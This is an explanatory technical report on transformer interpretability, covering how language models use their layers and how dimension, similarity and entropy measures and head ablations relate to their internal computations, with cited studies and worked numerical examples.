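A model can avoid the limit on depth by writing its intermediate results as text. If it writes "Texas" before it names the capital, the word enters the next forward pass as a token at the first layer. Every layer is then available for the second lookup, so the model doesn't need a second copy of the fact in its upper layers. Back-patching has a similar effect on a single vector, but Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better in practice.

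A one-layer transformer can search a tree if it writes out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one that writes the path from the goal to the root one node at a time and then reverses it. This model takes its backward steps at successive token positions, whereas the six-layer model takes them in successive layers.

The attention heads have to bring the right information to each new position. Consider a model that checks whether the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 contains an odd number of ones, writing "odd" or "even" after each digit it counts. Each step has the form

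sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where sₜ₋₁ is the last result written and xₜ is the next digit. The model needs attention that moves one digit further along the input at every step. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found specialised attention for iterative reasoning in transformers trained in a controlled setting, and called the heads responsible iteration heads. They followed the heads' development during training and measured how well the resulting skill transferred between tasks.

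Models may not use more of their layers for harder problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) measures how many layers do substantial computation before the rest make only minor refinements. This number grew with model size but remained a stable share of all layers. It was about the same for easy language questions and competition mathematics. Training Qwen 2.5 models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did not raise it significantly. The better reasoning of those models therefore probably comes more from better use of written steps, or from different computations in the same layers, than from deeper chains in each forward pass.

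An average over many tokens could hide a few that need a long chain. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that when a recalled fact spans several tokens, the first token needs more layers than the rest. Training also affects how models use their depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models after further training on a relational reasoning task. Models whose training preserved their general language ability did not reach plausible answers sooner on easier problems, but they did start combining information from different positions at an earlier layer when the problems were harder.

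## Measuring whole layers: dimension, similarity and decodability

Besides tracing circuits, researchers run many prompts through a model and measure the set of vectors at each layer, usually keeping only the last token's vector from each prompt. Each measure captures only one property of the set, so the same layer can look expanded on one measure and compressed on another.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

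A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Likewise, the vectors in a layer may have 4,096 coordinates but vary in far fewer independent ways.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its closest and second-closest neighbours. If the density of points is even nearby, the number of points within a radius r grows as rᵈ, where d is the dimension. When d is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, describe the distribution of the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which implies

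P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first for 44% of points. In twenty dimensions, this happens for only 0.03% of them. The value of d that makes N observed ratios most probable is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Four invented points show the calculation, although a real estimate needs thousands:

| Point | r₁ | r₂ | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
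| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.00 | 0.693 |

The logarithms add up to 1.417, so d is 4 / 1.417, or about 2.8. Ratios of 1.02, 1.04, 1.08 and 1.15 would give 14.5.

Rotating the cloud or doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimate therefore doesn't show which directions vary, what they encode, or whether the unembedding uses them. Noise can also inflate it, because it depends on the smallest distances in the data. A later version, GRIDE, reduces this problem by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th.

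### A high-dimensional phase

Valeriani and colleagues applied TwoNN to transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In three protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the rest, and rose again at the end. They also measured how often a protein's nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives. This share was highest, at about 0.8, in the low-dimensional layers after the peak, and fell to 0.4 in the last layer.

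Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for a similar pattern in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and estimated the dimension of the last-token vectors. The dimension was on the order of 10, although the vectors have 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7 of 32, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23.

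The peak seems to depend on processing real language. On shuffled text, the dimension stayed low in every layer, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. Probes became worse at recovering sentence length around the start of the peak. Probes for ungrammatical or incoherent sentences and classifiers for sentiment and toxicity reached roughly their best accuracy within it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks the model's first full linguistic abstraction of its input. OPT supports this conclusion, because both the peak and the changes in accuracy came late in that model.

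They also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better (rank correlation 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error). This evidence is limited, since the 15 data points come from only five models. The link between a higher peak and better prediction was weaker and not statistically significant.

The two groups disagree about where meaning emerges. Valeriani and colleagues place it in the low-dimensional layers after the peak, and a preliminary test on sentiment in Llama 2 70B supported this. Their different methods probably explain part of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors over all positions and tested whether neighbouring points shared a label, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. A classifier can detect a label from differences along a direction even when those differences are too small to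 affect which points are neighbours.

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them new to this kind of test. They also compared sentences that differed only in a single repeated word, such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and the same sentence with "that" in place of "and". Using "that" nests one clause inside another, and in most models the nested sentences had the higher dimension from around the peak onwards.

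Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak clearly changed more predictions. For nesting, this is causal evidence that those layers matter, but removing a layer changes much more than the dimension of its vectors. Two other kinds of difficult sentence, those with a clause in the middle and those with an ambiguous clause, also had a higher dimension in some layers but showed no such dip.

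### What the dimension estimate responds to

The curve's shape varies less than its height. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose vectors had 768 to 2,048 coordinates, but in Baroni and colleagues' data, the maximum depended largely on the length of the text.

The measured dimension also depends on the final words of the prompts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, first found that nouns had a much higher dimension than prepositions in Qwen3-8B. But their noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, and their preposition sample about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, 400 times each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

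This happens because vectors for the same final word cluster together. Suppose 10,000 prompts end in 25 different words. A point's 128 nearest neighbours can then all share its final word, and the estimate measures how context changes the vector for one word. If the prompts end in 5,000 words, each used twice, at least 127 of those neighbours end in another word, and the estimate measures differences between words. Osman and colleagues predicted that the change would begin when the number of prompts per word equals the number of neighbours, and the data matched this at all six neighbourhood sizes they tried.

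This confound matters most when comparing different texts. It cannot easily explain a peak at intermediate depth, because the same prompts pass through every layer. But the clusters loosen in late layers, which may affect the curve there.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise the more basic objection that estimates of dimension can rise across layers when the true dimension cannot. They argue that almost all neural networks consist of layers that never stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. Such layers can fold or flatten a surface but cannot raise its dimension. For text, the true dimension is zero at every layer, since a finite set of token sequences produces only separate points. Yet the estimates rose in the early layers of all three language models they tested.

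The estimates rise because the points move apart in the early layers, where the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If the nearer distance, r₁, goes from 1 to 3 and the farther one, r₂, from 1.5 to 3.5, the ratio r₂/r₁ falls from 1.5 to 1.17, which raises the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer found that the curves closely resemble those for entropy, a measure of how evenly the vectors spread across linear directions. The peak is a reproducible property of the cloud, but it is probably safer to interpret it as spread over more directions, rather than as the dimension of an underlying surface.

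### Similarity between layers

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers on the same prompts. Let X and Y hold the two layers' vectors, one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is 1 if one cloud is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no coordinate of one correlates with any coordinate of the other.

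Neighbour overlap uses only each point's k nearest neighbours:

overlap = average over the prompts of (neighbours in common / k)

If a prompt's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C in one layer and A, B and D in the next, its overlap is 2/3. In the protein models, consecutive layers had an overlap of about 0.5 in the first 40% of the network, where the dimension peaked. In the larger models, the overlap then rose above 0.9.

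Two layers can have a high similarity score even if they do different things. In the invented model from the start of this report, suppose the vectors for Italian and French landmarks are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2), and a layer moves them to (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). The distances between the points stay the same, so both similarity scores are 1. But the unembedding uses the first coordinate as the score for "Rome". That score was 0 for every landmark before the move, and afterwards it is 2 for Italian landmarks and −2 for French ones.

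CKA can also stay close to 1 when a layer makes a small addition that determines the answer. Suppose four vectors are (10, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (−10, 0), and a layer changes them to (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The second coordinate now holds the answer, but CKA between the two layers is 0.99995 because the first coordinate accounts for almost all the variation. A large change in directions that no later component uses also lowers CKA without affecting the output.

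Cheng and colleagues tried both measures on language models but could interpret only the CKA results. They mainly used a third measure, information imbalance. It takes each point's nearest neighbour in one layer, finds that neighbour's average rank in the other, and multiplies by 2/N, where N is the number of points. With 10,000 prompts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1, which they treated as low. Points that were close in the peak layers were often far apart in the input layer, so the model had rearranged them. Points that were nearest neighbours in one model's peak layers also tended to be close in another model's.

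### Why intermediate layers often give the best features

A user can sort or search texts with the vectors from any layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

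They suggest that intermediate layers have discarded superficial detail while keeping the information these tasks need, and that the last layer is too specialised for predicting the next token. Comparisons with image models support the claim about the last layer. In four models that do not predict image patches in sequence, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. In AIM, which does predict patches in sequence, accuracy peaked at intermediate depth, as in language models. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

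To study compression, Skean and colleagues used entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along the i-th principal direction, then

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If four directions have equal shares, the entropy S is 1.39 and the effective number of directions, e^S, is 4. With shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the effective number is only 1.2. For the tokens within a single prompt, entropy dipped in the middle layers of Pythia but stayed high throughout BERT, in which each position can also use later tokens.

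This dip may seem to contradict the peak in dimension at a similar depth, but the measurements describe different clouds:

| Researchers | Points in the cloud | Measure | Result at intermediate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of many prompts | Dimension | Peak |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens of many prompts | Dimension and entropy | Both high after an early rise |
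| Valeriani and colleagues | Averages over whole proteins or images | Dimension | Early peak, then a low stretch |
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Entropy | Dip in Pythia |

A layer can draw the tokens of each sentence together while it moves different sentences apart. Pooling can matter less when each point still represents a whole input. In an image network, Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging over positions lowered the dimension but left the shape of its curve across layers much the same.

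Prompts also change the entropy curve. Repeating tokens deepened the dip in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, while random tokens raised entropy mainly in the early layers.

Skean and colleagues found that their measures correlated strongly with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. But neighbouring layers share most of their contents, so the data contain fewer independent observations than there are layers. Like a probe's success, good task performance also shows only that an outside program can use the vectors.

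### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) took GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and deleted each layer in turn or swapped it with its neighbour. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that some of the middle layers' operations can happen in either order.

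The first layer was the exception, since deleting or swapping it made the predictions almost useless. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that deleting the first layer had this effect, while deleting any other layer barely changed the predictions. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers also severely damaged the predictions.

From these results and several measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

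| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Sensitivity to deletion; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text | Better probe accuracy, but little progress towards the prediction under the logit lens |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Larger role for MLP layers; neurons that promote particular tokens |
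| Residual sharpening | Remove features that interfere with the prediction | More neurons that suppress tokens than promote them |

The deletions provide causal evidence, but the stage names are interpretations of patterns that occur at similar depths. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may follow a different course.

A model can also be robust on ordinary text even if some of its circuits need particular layers. Many tokens are easy to predict, so a model could lose a rarely used ability with little effect on its average accuracy. Baroni and colleagues' deletions had larger effects on nested sentences than on flat ones, a difference that an average over all text would hide. Backup heads may also make a layer look less important than it normally is.

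### The path through the layers

A researcher can also follow one prompt from layer to layer instead of comparing clouds of vectors. If hₗ is the prompt's vector after layer l, the step vₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁ is what that layer added. The length of the path is the sum of the lengths of the steps, and its curvature is the average angle between each step and the next. Either measure can be high while the other is low.

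In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) calculated both for 150 short prompts in three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly using averages over all token positions. The mean angle was 41–48° for prompts that required reasoning and 15–18° for small variations in wording. The vectors changed direction least between consecutive layers in the middle half of each model.

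Pandey and colleagues describe all their findings as observational. They used 30 prompts of each kind, so differences in length or vocabulary could explain part of the contrast, and the experiment doesn't show that a sharper turn is connected to more computation. The evidence for their result on ambiguous words is weaker still, because the caption of the main figure refers to mock data.

### Abstract geometry and successful inference

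Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied a task in which a hidden rule sometimes reverses. The model sees a nonsense word such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. After a reversal, the correct answer to every word switches from "left" to "right" or from "right" to "left". A model that has only memorised the answer to each word must relearn them one by one, but a model that infers the reversal can correct all its answers after a single mistake. In the sessions where language models showed such inference, their accuracy rose to about 80% on the trial after the mistake.

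Zeng and Wang then measured whether the vectors represent the current rule in the same way for every word. Suppose the reversal shifts the vectors for both "baf" and "teq" by (0, 1). The shifts are parallel, and a boundary that separates the two rules for "baf" also works for "teq". If "teq" instead shifts by (0, −1), each word still has its own boundary, but the boundary for "baf" gives the wrong rule for "teq". The shifts were closer to parallel in sessions with successful inference, especially in the higher layers. Lower layers mainly encoded which word the model had seen.

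Two training experiments go beyond this correlation. Fine-tuning models on sequences from the task made the shifts about 33% more parallel. When Zeng and Wang instead trained the higher layers towards the abstract geometry, generalisable inference became 2.7 times as common. The second result is better evidence that the geometry helps, because the training targeted it directly. But the changes to the model's weights could also have improved its use of feedback in some other way.

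## Explaining changes in geometry by the heads that cause them

Plotting dimension or similarity by layer shows where the cloud of vectors changes, but not which components change it. Researchers can find out by removing some components and measuring the cloud again. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) did this for few-shot classification in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. Their prompts end with an item such as "I like this movie. Sentiment:", which the model should label "positive" or "negative".

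### Separability limits accuracy

Consider the last-layer vectors h at the final colon for many film reviews. A direction u puts a positive review on the correct side if u · h ≥ 0, and a negative one if u · h < 0. The separability along u is the share of reviews on the correct side, and S\* is the highest share that any direction achieves. Yang and colleagues proved that

accuracy ≤ S\*

The proof uses the unembedding vectors e₁ and e₂ for "positive" and "negative". The model ranks "positive" at least as high as "negative" when (e₁ − e₂) · h ≥ 0, so e₁ − e₂ is one of the possible directions and can't be more accurate than the best one. Competition from other tokens can only lower accuracy further.

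Accuracy reaches S\* if one of the two labels outscores all other tokens on every prompt (output alignment) and e₁ − e₂ points the same way as the best direction (directional alignment). With more than two equally common labels, the limit is the average separability over all pairs of labels.

A case with two dimensions shows the difference between separability and alignment. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "positive" and (−1, 0) for "negative", so only the first coordinate affects the answer. An early layer has put positive reviews at 2 on the second coordinate and negative reviews at −2. A later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 1.5 and adds the result to the first:

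| Review | Before the update | Answer | After the update | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 2) | positive | (4, 2) | positive |
| Positive | (−1, 2) | negative | (2, 2) | positive |
| Negative | (1, −2) | positive | (−2, −2) | negative |
| Negative | (−1, −2) | negative | (−4, −2) | negative |

S\* is 100% both before and after the update, but accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

Other measures that Yang and colleagues used also change. The share of the variance along the first axis rises from 20% to 71%. The effective dimension falls from 1.47 to 1.04, where

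effective dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

and λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The cloud becomes narrower because most of its variation now lies along one line.

### Separation first, alignment later

The experiments used seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Three of the six datasets test whether one statement follows from another. The other three cover film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, and types of question. Most prompts contained eight examples.

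Yang and colleagues estimated S\* at each layer by training a logistic classifier on half of the vectors and testing it on the rest. The theorem requires a boundary through the origin, but this classifier's boundary can lie away from it, so its accuracy can exceed the true limit.

In every model, separability rose quickly in the early layers while alignment stayed low. Separability then levelled off and alignment rose sharply. The effective dimension rose and then fell, as in the invented case. When the prompts contained no examples, the effective dimension rose without falling, and alignment increased much less.

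The examples made little difference to separability. In Llama 2 70B, removing them lowered it only slightly, but average accuracy fell from 80.6% to 0.2%. The model therefore distinguishes the reviews without examples but does not turn the distinction into the required label. Guessing between the labels would score far higher than 0.2%, so some other token must usually outscore every label. The examples may help largely by showing the model which words count as answers.

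Replacing the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#" separated a label's meaning from its spelling. On one of the inference datasets, "False" appeared among the tokens decoded from the main directions of the cloud at layer 24 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The symbols first appeared at layer 45, and the two kinds of label then competed up to the last layer. With ordinary labels, the depth of the transition depended on the dataset. Words related to the labels appeared at layer 21 for film reviews, but only at layer 52 for sentences labeled subjective or objective.

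*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) replicated the order of the two phases on three datasets, including a set of news articles that Yang and colleagues had not used. Separability peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment rose only in the final layers.

### Removing heads and measuring again

Yang and colleagues then scored how strongly each head behaves as a previous-token head or an induction head. In their usage, an induction head attends from the final colon to the labels in the examples. They set the outputs of the top 10% of each kind to zero and repeated the measurements.

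Removing the previous-token heads substantially reduced separability. Removing the induction heads left separability largely intact but severely reduced alignment. Accuracy fell in both cases:

| Model | Intact | No previous-token heads | No induction heads | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.1% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.8% | 23.2% | 1.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.6% | 33.1% | 2.5% | 79.1% |
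| Llama 3 8B | 76.2% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 66.2% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.1% | 25.6% | 5.7% | 40.8% |

The evidence is strongest for Llama 2 13B and the two 70B models, where removing random heads did little harm. In the other four models, doing so lowered accuracy by 27 to 38 points, so part of the effect in those models comes from damage that removing any heads would cause.

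The term "induction heads" is also broader here than usual. It covers any head that attends to the example labels, whether or not the head searches for a match to the current text. The group may include many FV heads, since these also attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

The two ablations are not independent either, because induction heads normally rely on what previous-token heads write. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to zero. That baseline is very low, but the dependence is what we would expect from the induction algorithm. In Llama 2 70B, when the prompt contained no examples, removing previous-token heads still damaged separability, while removing induction heads had almost no effect. The previous-token heads must therefore contribute to separability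 in some way other than supplying induction heads with information about the examples.

Induction heads can also help when the correct label is missing from the prompt. Yang and colleagues asked models for the professions of famous people, leaving out every example with the right profession. Llama 2 70B scored 57.8% intact, 37.8% without induction heads and 1.1% without previous-token heads. But in Llama 3 8B, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing previous-token heads did, so the relative importance of the two groups varies between models.

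All of these results concern classification with short, fixed labels. A theorem about separating two labels doesn't directly apply to a paragraph of text, where many answers may be acceptable.

### Alignment as two movements

The later paper on recognition and learning heads splits alignment into two changes. When there are two labels, their unembedding vectors span a plane. A hidden state can move closer to that plane, which favours the labels over other words, or it can turn within the plane towards the correct label.

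Yang and colleagues added the outputs of the top 3% of each kind of head to vectors from an earlier layer. Recognition heads moved the vectors closer to the label space, while learning heads turned them towards the correct label. This fits the near-zero accuracy without examples, since a vector far from the label space usually produces a word that isn't a label.

The scores used to choose the heads partly guarantee this result, because a high recognition score already means a large output in the label space. The ablations described earlier are more independent evidence, because they measured the model's answers.

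On film reviews in Llama 3 8B, recognition heads were in significantly later layers than learning heads, so some of the turn towards the correct label can begin before most of the movement into the label space.

### A grid made by previous-token heads

Previous-token heads can also affect how a model's vectors are arranged in a task with no labels. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* examines Llama 3.1 8B on a random walk through a 4 × 4 grid of words such as "apple" and "bird", so each word in the prompt is a grid neighbour of the word before it. After 1,400 words, the average vectors for the 16 words, projected onto their two main directions, form a recognisable copy of the grid.

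Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads broke up the grid, but removing the 32 strongest induction heads did not. A simple explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with a neighbour's. If N is the number of neighbours of word i, averaging over many visits gives roughly

new vector for i = eᵢ + (1/N) Σ eⱼ, summed over its neighbours j

When the researchers applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, the grid appeared. The formula leaves out the head's OV matrix and the MLP layers. It also does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the prompt, even though the previous-token heads are active from the start.

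### One large vector behind the entropy dip

Some changes in geometry don't start with attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced the middle-layer dip in entropy among a prompt's tokens to the vector at the first position, which becomes extremely long.

If M is the squared length of that vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest principal direction accounts for at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, where the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, so one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total and the entropy must be low.

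Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B adds at the first position. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The attention heads also stopped concentrating on the first token. This concentration normally lets them add almost nothing to the residual stream.

This is strong causal evidence that a single token with little content can produce the dip, even if the other vectors remain as varied as before. The peak in intrinsic dimension comes from the last tokens of many prompts, a set that does not include this long first vector.

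### What a head does on average

The experiments so far start with a known kind of head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) instead starts with the average behaviour of every head and treats the remainder as computation specific to the context. In physics, a "mean field" replaces many individual interactions with their average.

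For each head, they measured P(s, t), the average attention that tokens of type s pay to tokens of type t, where a type is an entry in the vocabulary. If cₜ is the average vector of type t at that layer and v is the function that turns a vector into the head's output, the predicted contribution to type s is

ẑₛ = Σ P(s, t) v(cₜ), summed over all types t

Adler and colleagues predicted the average for the next layer by adding the contributions of all heads to cₛ and applying the MLP layer once to the result. Starting from the embeddings, they repeated this for every layer without running any text through the network. They estimated P for the 1,000 most frequent types from up to 2 million tokens of web text.

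The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual type averages, after subtracting the overall mean:

| Prediction | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Each token on its own, without context | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The prediction is good, but a token's identity alone accounts for much of the movement, especially in GPT-2. The method works less well for two Llama models. Their average attention is just as predictable, but applying the MLP layer to an average vector poorly approximates the average of its actual outputs.

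The type averages cannot explain the two phases in classification. Every classification prompt ends in a colon, and this method predicts the same average vector for every colon, so it can't distinguish a positive review from a negative one.

### Measuring the remainder

A second version of the mean field makes a prediction for each context. It takes the head's average attention to the token types that are present and rescales it to sum to 1. Suppose the average weights for three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the average values of these tokens are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), the predicted output is (1, 1). In this particular text, however, the head gives the second token 0.9 of its attention and the others 0.05 each, so its output is (0.2, 3.6). The deviation is

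1 − cosine similarity between actual and predicted output

or about 0.25 here. The token values can also differ from their averages, which adds to the deviation.

Adler and colleagues replaced every head's output with this prediction at 19 points in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They did this only at positions holding one of the 1,000 frequent types, which make up about 65% of the text. Until about step 100, the replacement barely affected the loss, although the loss had fallen by more than 3 nats by then. The prediction ignores word order, so these early models had gained almost nothing from attention that depends on order.

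After step 128 the replacement worsened performance, and the effect grew steeply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. The timing was the same in all three models. In Pythia-160M, the heads with the largest average deviation also began to overlap with the induction heads. The correlation between average deviation and induction score was not significant up to step 256 and peaked at 0.71 during the transition.

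The match in early training is not very surprising, because the heads had barely begun to attend selectively, and replacing nearly uniform attention with its average changes little. The later increase is more informative because it shows that the model had come to depend on attention patterns that the average does not capture.

Deviation does not measure a head's importance. Three well-known induction heads in GPT-2 small rank among the top 20 of its 144 heads by deviation, while the previous-token heads whose output they use rank near the bottom. A head that always attends one token back is easy to predict on average, even if later heads depend on it.

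### Comparing deviation with causal effects

Adler and colleagues also used deviation to choose heads for function vectors. For each head, they subtracted its expected output at a colon from its average output on a task's few-shot prompts, and selected the ten heads with the largest difference. This takes one forward pass per prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues' method patches each head separately.

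In Gemma-2 2B, the two methods shared only two or three of their ten heads. The table gives the accuracy on prompts without examples after adding either the heads' average outputs or their deviations from the expected output:

| Task | Causal heads, outputs | Causal heads, deviations | Deviation heads, outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
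| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The original causal method averages 38% over the six tasks and the full deviation method 39%, but the two methods have opposite results on individual tasks. Choosing heads by causal effect and adding their deviations gives the best average, 58%. In GPT-J, the methods shared four to seven heads and performed about equally well on the three tasks tested.

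The failures on capitals and currencies show that a head can behave very unusually on a task without carrying a usable representation of it. Measuring deviation takes little compute and can identify candidate heads, but they still need a causal test.

### Matching mechanisms to measured phases

It is tempting to line up the known mechanisms with the phases in whole-layer measurements. The table uses layer number divided by the number of layers as the depth:

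| Mechanism | Model | Depth | Change in the cloud | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Seven Llama and Gemma models | Early layers | Separability rises | Ablation |
| Heads that attend to example labels | The same seven | From about 30–40% | Alignment rises | Ablation |
| MLP output at the first token | Llama 3 8B | First layer | Entropy within a prompt falls | Ablation |
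| MLP layers that enrich the subject | GPT-2 XL | Around 31% | Peak in intrinsic dimension | Depth only |
| FV heads chosen by causal effect | Gemma-2 2B | 46–58% | Peak in intrinsic dimension | Depth only |
| MLP layer that adds a relation vector | GPT-2 Medium | 79% | Late rise in alignment | Depth only |
| Name-movers | GPT-2 small | 75–83% | Late rise in alignment | Depth only |

Many of the matches based on depth come from different models and prompts. The phases are also so wide that some agreement is likely by chance. In four of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the dimension peak extended from about 20% to 63% of the depth, so a mechanism at a random layer would fall within it more than 40% of the time. On ordinary text, Baroni and colleagues found a second peak in the late layers of their OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models, so late mechanisms can also match a peak.

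The case for explaining changes in geometry is somewhat stronger for relation vectors and name-movers. Both raise the score of the correct answer, so they must move the vector in a direction that affects the unembedding's output. However, the experiments on them measured only the scores of particular words, not how a whole cloud of vectors changed.

Among the cases that have not been tested directly, Gemma-2 2B offers the closest match between heads and geometry. Using interventions, Bakalova and colleagues found that the model first exchanges information among the examples and then gathers it at the final position. These two stages resemble early separation followed by late alignment. The causally selected FV heads are in layers 12 to 15 of 26, where they could do the gathering. But the early exchange changes the vectors at the examples, while Yang and colleagues measured separability at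 the final colon. Cutting the connections between the examples and measuring separation and alignment again would test whether the exchange contributes to either.

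## When representations and causal mechanisms disagree

A mechanism and a change in the geometry of the representations can occur in the same layer without being related. Probes, similarity scores, ablation and patching can each mislead researchers about what a model does, and a clear case of each has been studied.

### Intermediate results that the output does not read

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) describes small transformers trained on a task with an obvious step-by-step solution. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D. It must convert N to base B and give the digit at position D, counting from 0 on the right:

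y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 7 and D = 1, the quotient is about 36.4, which rounds down to 36. Dividing 36 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. That remainder is the middle digit of 513, which is 255 in base 7.

Three ten-layer models averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of N and B. At the position of D, a linear probe recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. A linear function of the raw numbers N, B and D reached only 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for the quotient. The models therefore seemed to calculate the quotient at D and pass it to the positions that produce the answer.

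To test this, Darade and Thorat changed only what the output positions read from the position of D. They took the replacement keys and values from a second prompt that differed in one of the three inputs:

| Input that differs | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions had been reading the quotient, a different N would have changed the answer. They read only which digit to give from D. A search for a small set of sufficient attention routes also found that N, B and D travelled mostly separately and met at the output positions. The set contained about 20% of the candidate routes and kept 93.4% accuracy.

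The probe succeeded partly because of information that was available before training. Probes recovered the intermediate values well from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

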